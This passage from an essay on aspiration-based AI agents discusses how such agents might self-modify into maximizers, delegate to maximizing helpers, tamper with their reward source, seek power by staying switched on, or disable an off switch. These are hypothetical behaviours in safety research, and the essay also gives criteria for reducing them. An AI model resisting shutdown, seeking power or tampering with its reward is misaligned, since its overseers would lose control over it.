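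An aspiration-based Sally doesn't need to. The feasibility interval for the coin toss runs from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top. Rescaling keeps it at the top after a win, so she aims for 10 and declines the first offer. With a target of 8.75, halfway up the interval, she would aim for 9.5 after a win and toss another coin to choose between the two prizes. If she became a maximizer before the first toss, she would expect 9 and miss her target. Dumas gives Armstrong's argument as his reason for aiming at an exact value. The change works in this respect, because becoming a maximizer for certain no longer meets the target unless the target is the maximum.

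Becoming a maximizer can still be part of a solution if it happens only with some probability. Sally could also average 8.75 by tossing a coin at the start and becoming a maximizer on heads and a minimizer on tails. A single coin toss between maximizing and minimizing solves every aspiration problem, and this version adds self-modification. The algorithm would consider it only if its world model included rewriting itself as an action, but nothing built into the algorithm counts against such an action.

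Delegation is harder to rule out. Another commenter pointed out that the easy way to satisfice is often to build a maximizing helper, which may keep going after the satisficer's goal is met. An exact target excludes a helper that keeps adding to the return during the episode, because the total would be too high, but not one that keeps collecting paperclips after the episode ends, when they no longer count. The SatisfIA group acknowledges that delegation is a difficulty for agents not meant to maximize.

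The comments also describe a gamble that exact targets don't exclude, which is a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise making none. Its expected value is 10, so if it were feasible, it would meet an aspiration of exactly 10. Yet the agent would almost certainly make no paperclips, and if it did make any, it would make more than anyone could want. A criterion that favors low variance would reject this gamble.

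One participant proposed a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise, which would give an agent a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that this is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement had become one about words. But the proposal differs from ordinary utility maximization, in which each outcome has a value and the agent maximizes the average of these values. Here the condition applies to the average number of paperclips, so it can hold even if no single outcome falls between 8 and 11. No utility function over outcomes gives an agent a reason to walk to the market with probability exactly 5/6. If the agent values walking more, it should always walk, and if it is indifferent, any probability will do.

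Bounding the reward is a common alternative to aiming for a target return. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) analyzes it in grid tasks where the reward depends on satisfying needs that grow over time. In some versions the agent can also tamper with the source of its reward. The paper proves that an agent that never solves the task gets a total reward of at most 0.75, whether it tampers, collects the same small rewards repeatedly or does both. Solving the task can yield more on every layout studied, so every optimal policy solves it. In the experiments, however, the agents did not solve the task in 1,749 episodes, and the highest discounted return in any of these was −0.535. An aspiration-based agent could meet a target above 0.75 only by solving the task at least some of the time, whereas it might meet a lower target without ever solving it.

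### Power and relabelled outcomes

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that any agent that chooses plans only by their expected utility tends to seek power, including agents that pick the plan whose expected utility is closest to a target. He supports this by counting utility functions. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 0, 3 and 6 to these three outcomes. An agent with a target of 3 always picks the outcome worth 3, so it stays on in four of the six cases.

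In general, if gaining power gives an agent n copies of the options it would otherwise have, at least n times as many relabelled versions of any utility function favor gaining power as favor the alternative. In realistic environments n can be enormous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* lists satisficers among the agents to which the theorems apply, along with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of plans, if they draw on all plans equally. The theorems apply because changing the agent's utility function can redirect it to almost any outcome, not because the agent optimizes.

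Heitzig replied that he saw no formal proof for the claim about all schemes based on expected utility. He read the reasoning as another counting argument, which seemed to assume that the agent picks a plan uniformly at random. SatisfIA's agents use safety criteria to choose a plan, so he did not see how the argument applied to them.

The first part of this reply is weak. Turner states a theorem for rules that depend only on expected utility, and it covers rules far from uniform choice, such as always taking the best plan. The second part is stronger, because a safety criterion can depend on features of an outcome other than its utility, such as whether the agent is still running, and the theorem doesn't cover rules that use such criteria. The theorem does still apply to an aspiration-based agent that has no such criteria and chooses at random among the plans that hit its target.

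Suppose that in the six cases the agent still needs an expected value of 3 but uses a criterion that minimises how often it stays on. If being switched off is worth 3, the agent always accepts it. If it is worth 0 or 6, the agent accepts it half the time and otherwise stays on for the other of those two values. Averaged over the six cases, the probability of staying on falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and it never exceeds 1/2. The criterion can't reduce the probability to zero, because the target sometimes requires an outcome that the agent can only reach by staying on. It also makes the agent gamble between 0 and 6 when it could have had 3 for certain, so reducing its power increases the variance.

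Turner acknowledges that his result doesn't account for how people specify rewards in practice. People who want apples, for example, don't label all outcomes at random. The theorem shows that most possible goals of a certain kind favor power, but not how often actual goals do.

In the same reply, Heitzig named measures of the agent's power as an important class of safety criteria. Candidates include the number of states the agent could reach and a penalty that Turner had proposed. Counting reachable states may take too much computation in a large environment, so the group was looking for approximations. The later work by Heitzig and Potham focuses on people's power instead of the agent's.

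### How rare unsafe plans have to be

Dima and colleagues assume that harmful actions are rare when they argue for choosing at random. Turner raises a problem with this in his discussion of quantilizers. Most random plans achieve nothing, and users will keep running the agent until it does something interesting, so the risk depends on how many of the interesting plans are safe. A target similarly rules out all the idle plans that don't reach it.

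Heitzig shares the concern about picking plans uniformly. He writes that unsafe ways to meet a goal may not be scarce enough, and gives this as his reason for wanting explicit safety criteria. The risk grows with the length of the episode. If 1% of the eligible actions at each step are harmful and the agent draws at random, it takes at least one harmful action in 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If a criterion gives every harmful action the worst score and every harmless one the best, and the softmin rule weights the best score ten times as heavily as the worst, the probability falls to about 10%. That is much lower, but still high for a serious harm. The calculation also assumes that the criterion is never wrong, whereas the two moderation rules in the orchard were wrong on the first example the group tried.

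A reader of the sequence objected that maximization is not the main problem, because an agent that aims for only a few trillion paperclips might still find it safest to get rid of the people who could interfere. An expected-value target weakens this argument somewhat, because it doesn't reward certainty. If an agent has a target of 10 expected paperclips, and people will switch it off with probability 1/2 before it makes any, it can meet the target by leaving the switch alone and making 20 whenever it isn't switched off. But it can also meet the target by disabling the switch and making 10, and the target gives no reason to prefer either plan.

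Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He thinks an AI system should refuse a task like making trillions of paperclips because the task would probably interfere with what other people want, and that a human jury might have to approve each plan of the most powerful systems. He expects such a system to reject almost all maximization goals and accept almost only aspirations, which is why he wants to know how to fulfill aspirations safely. He describes aspiration-based decisions as a potentially necessary ingredient of safe AI but not a complete plan for it.
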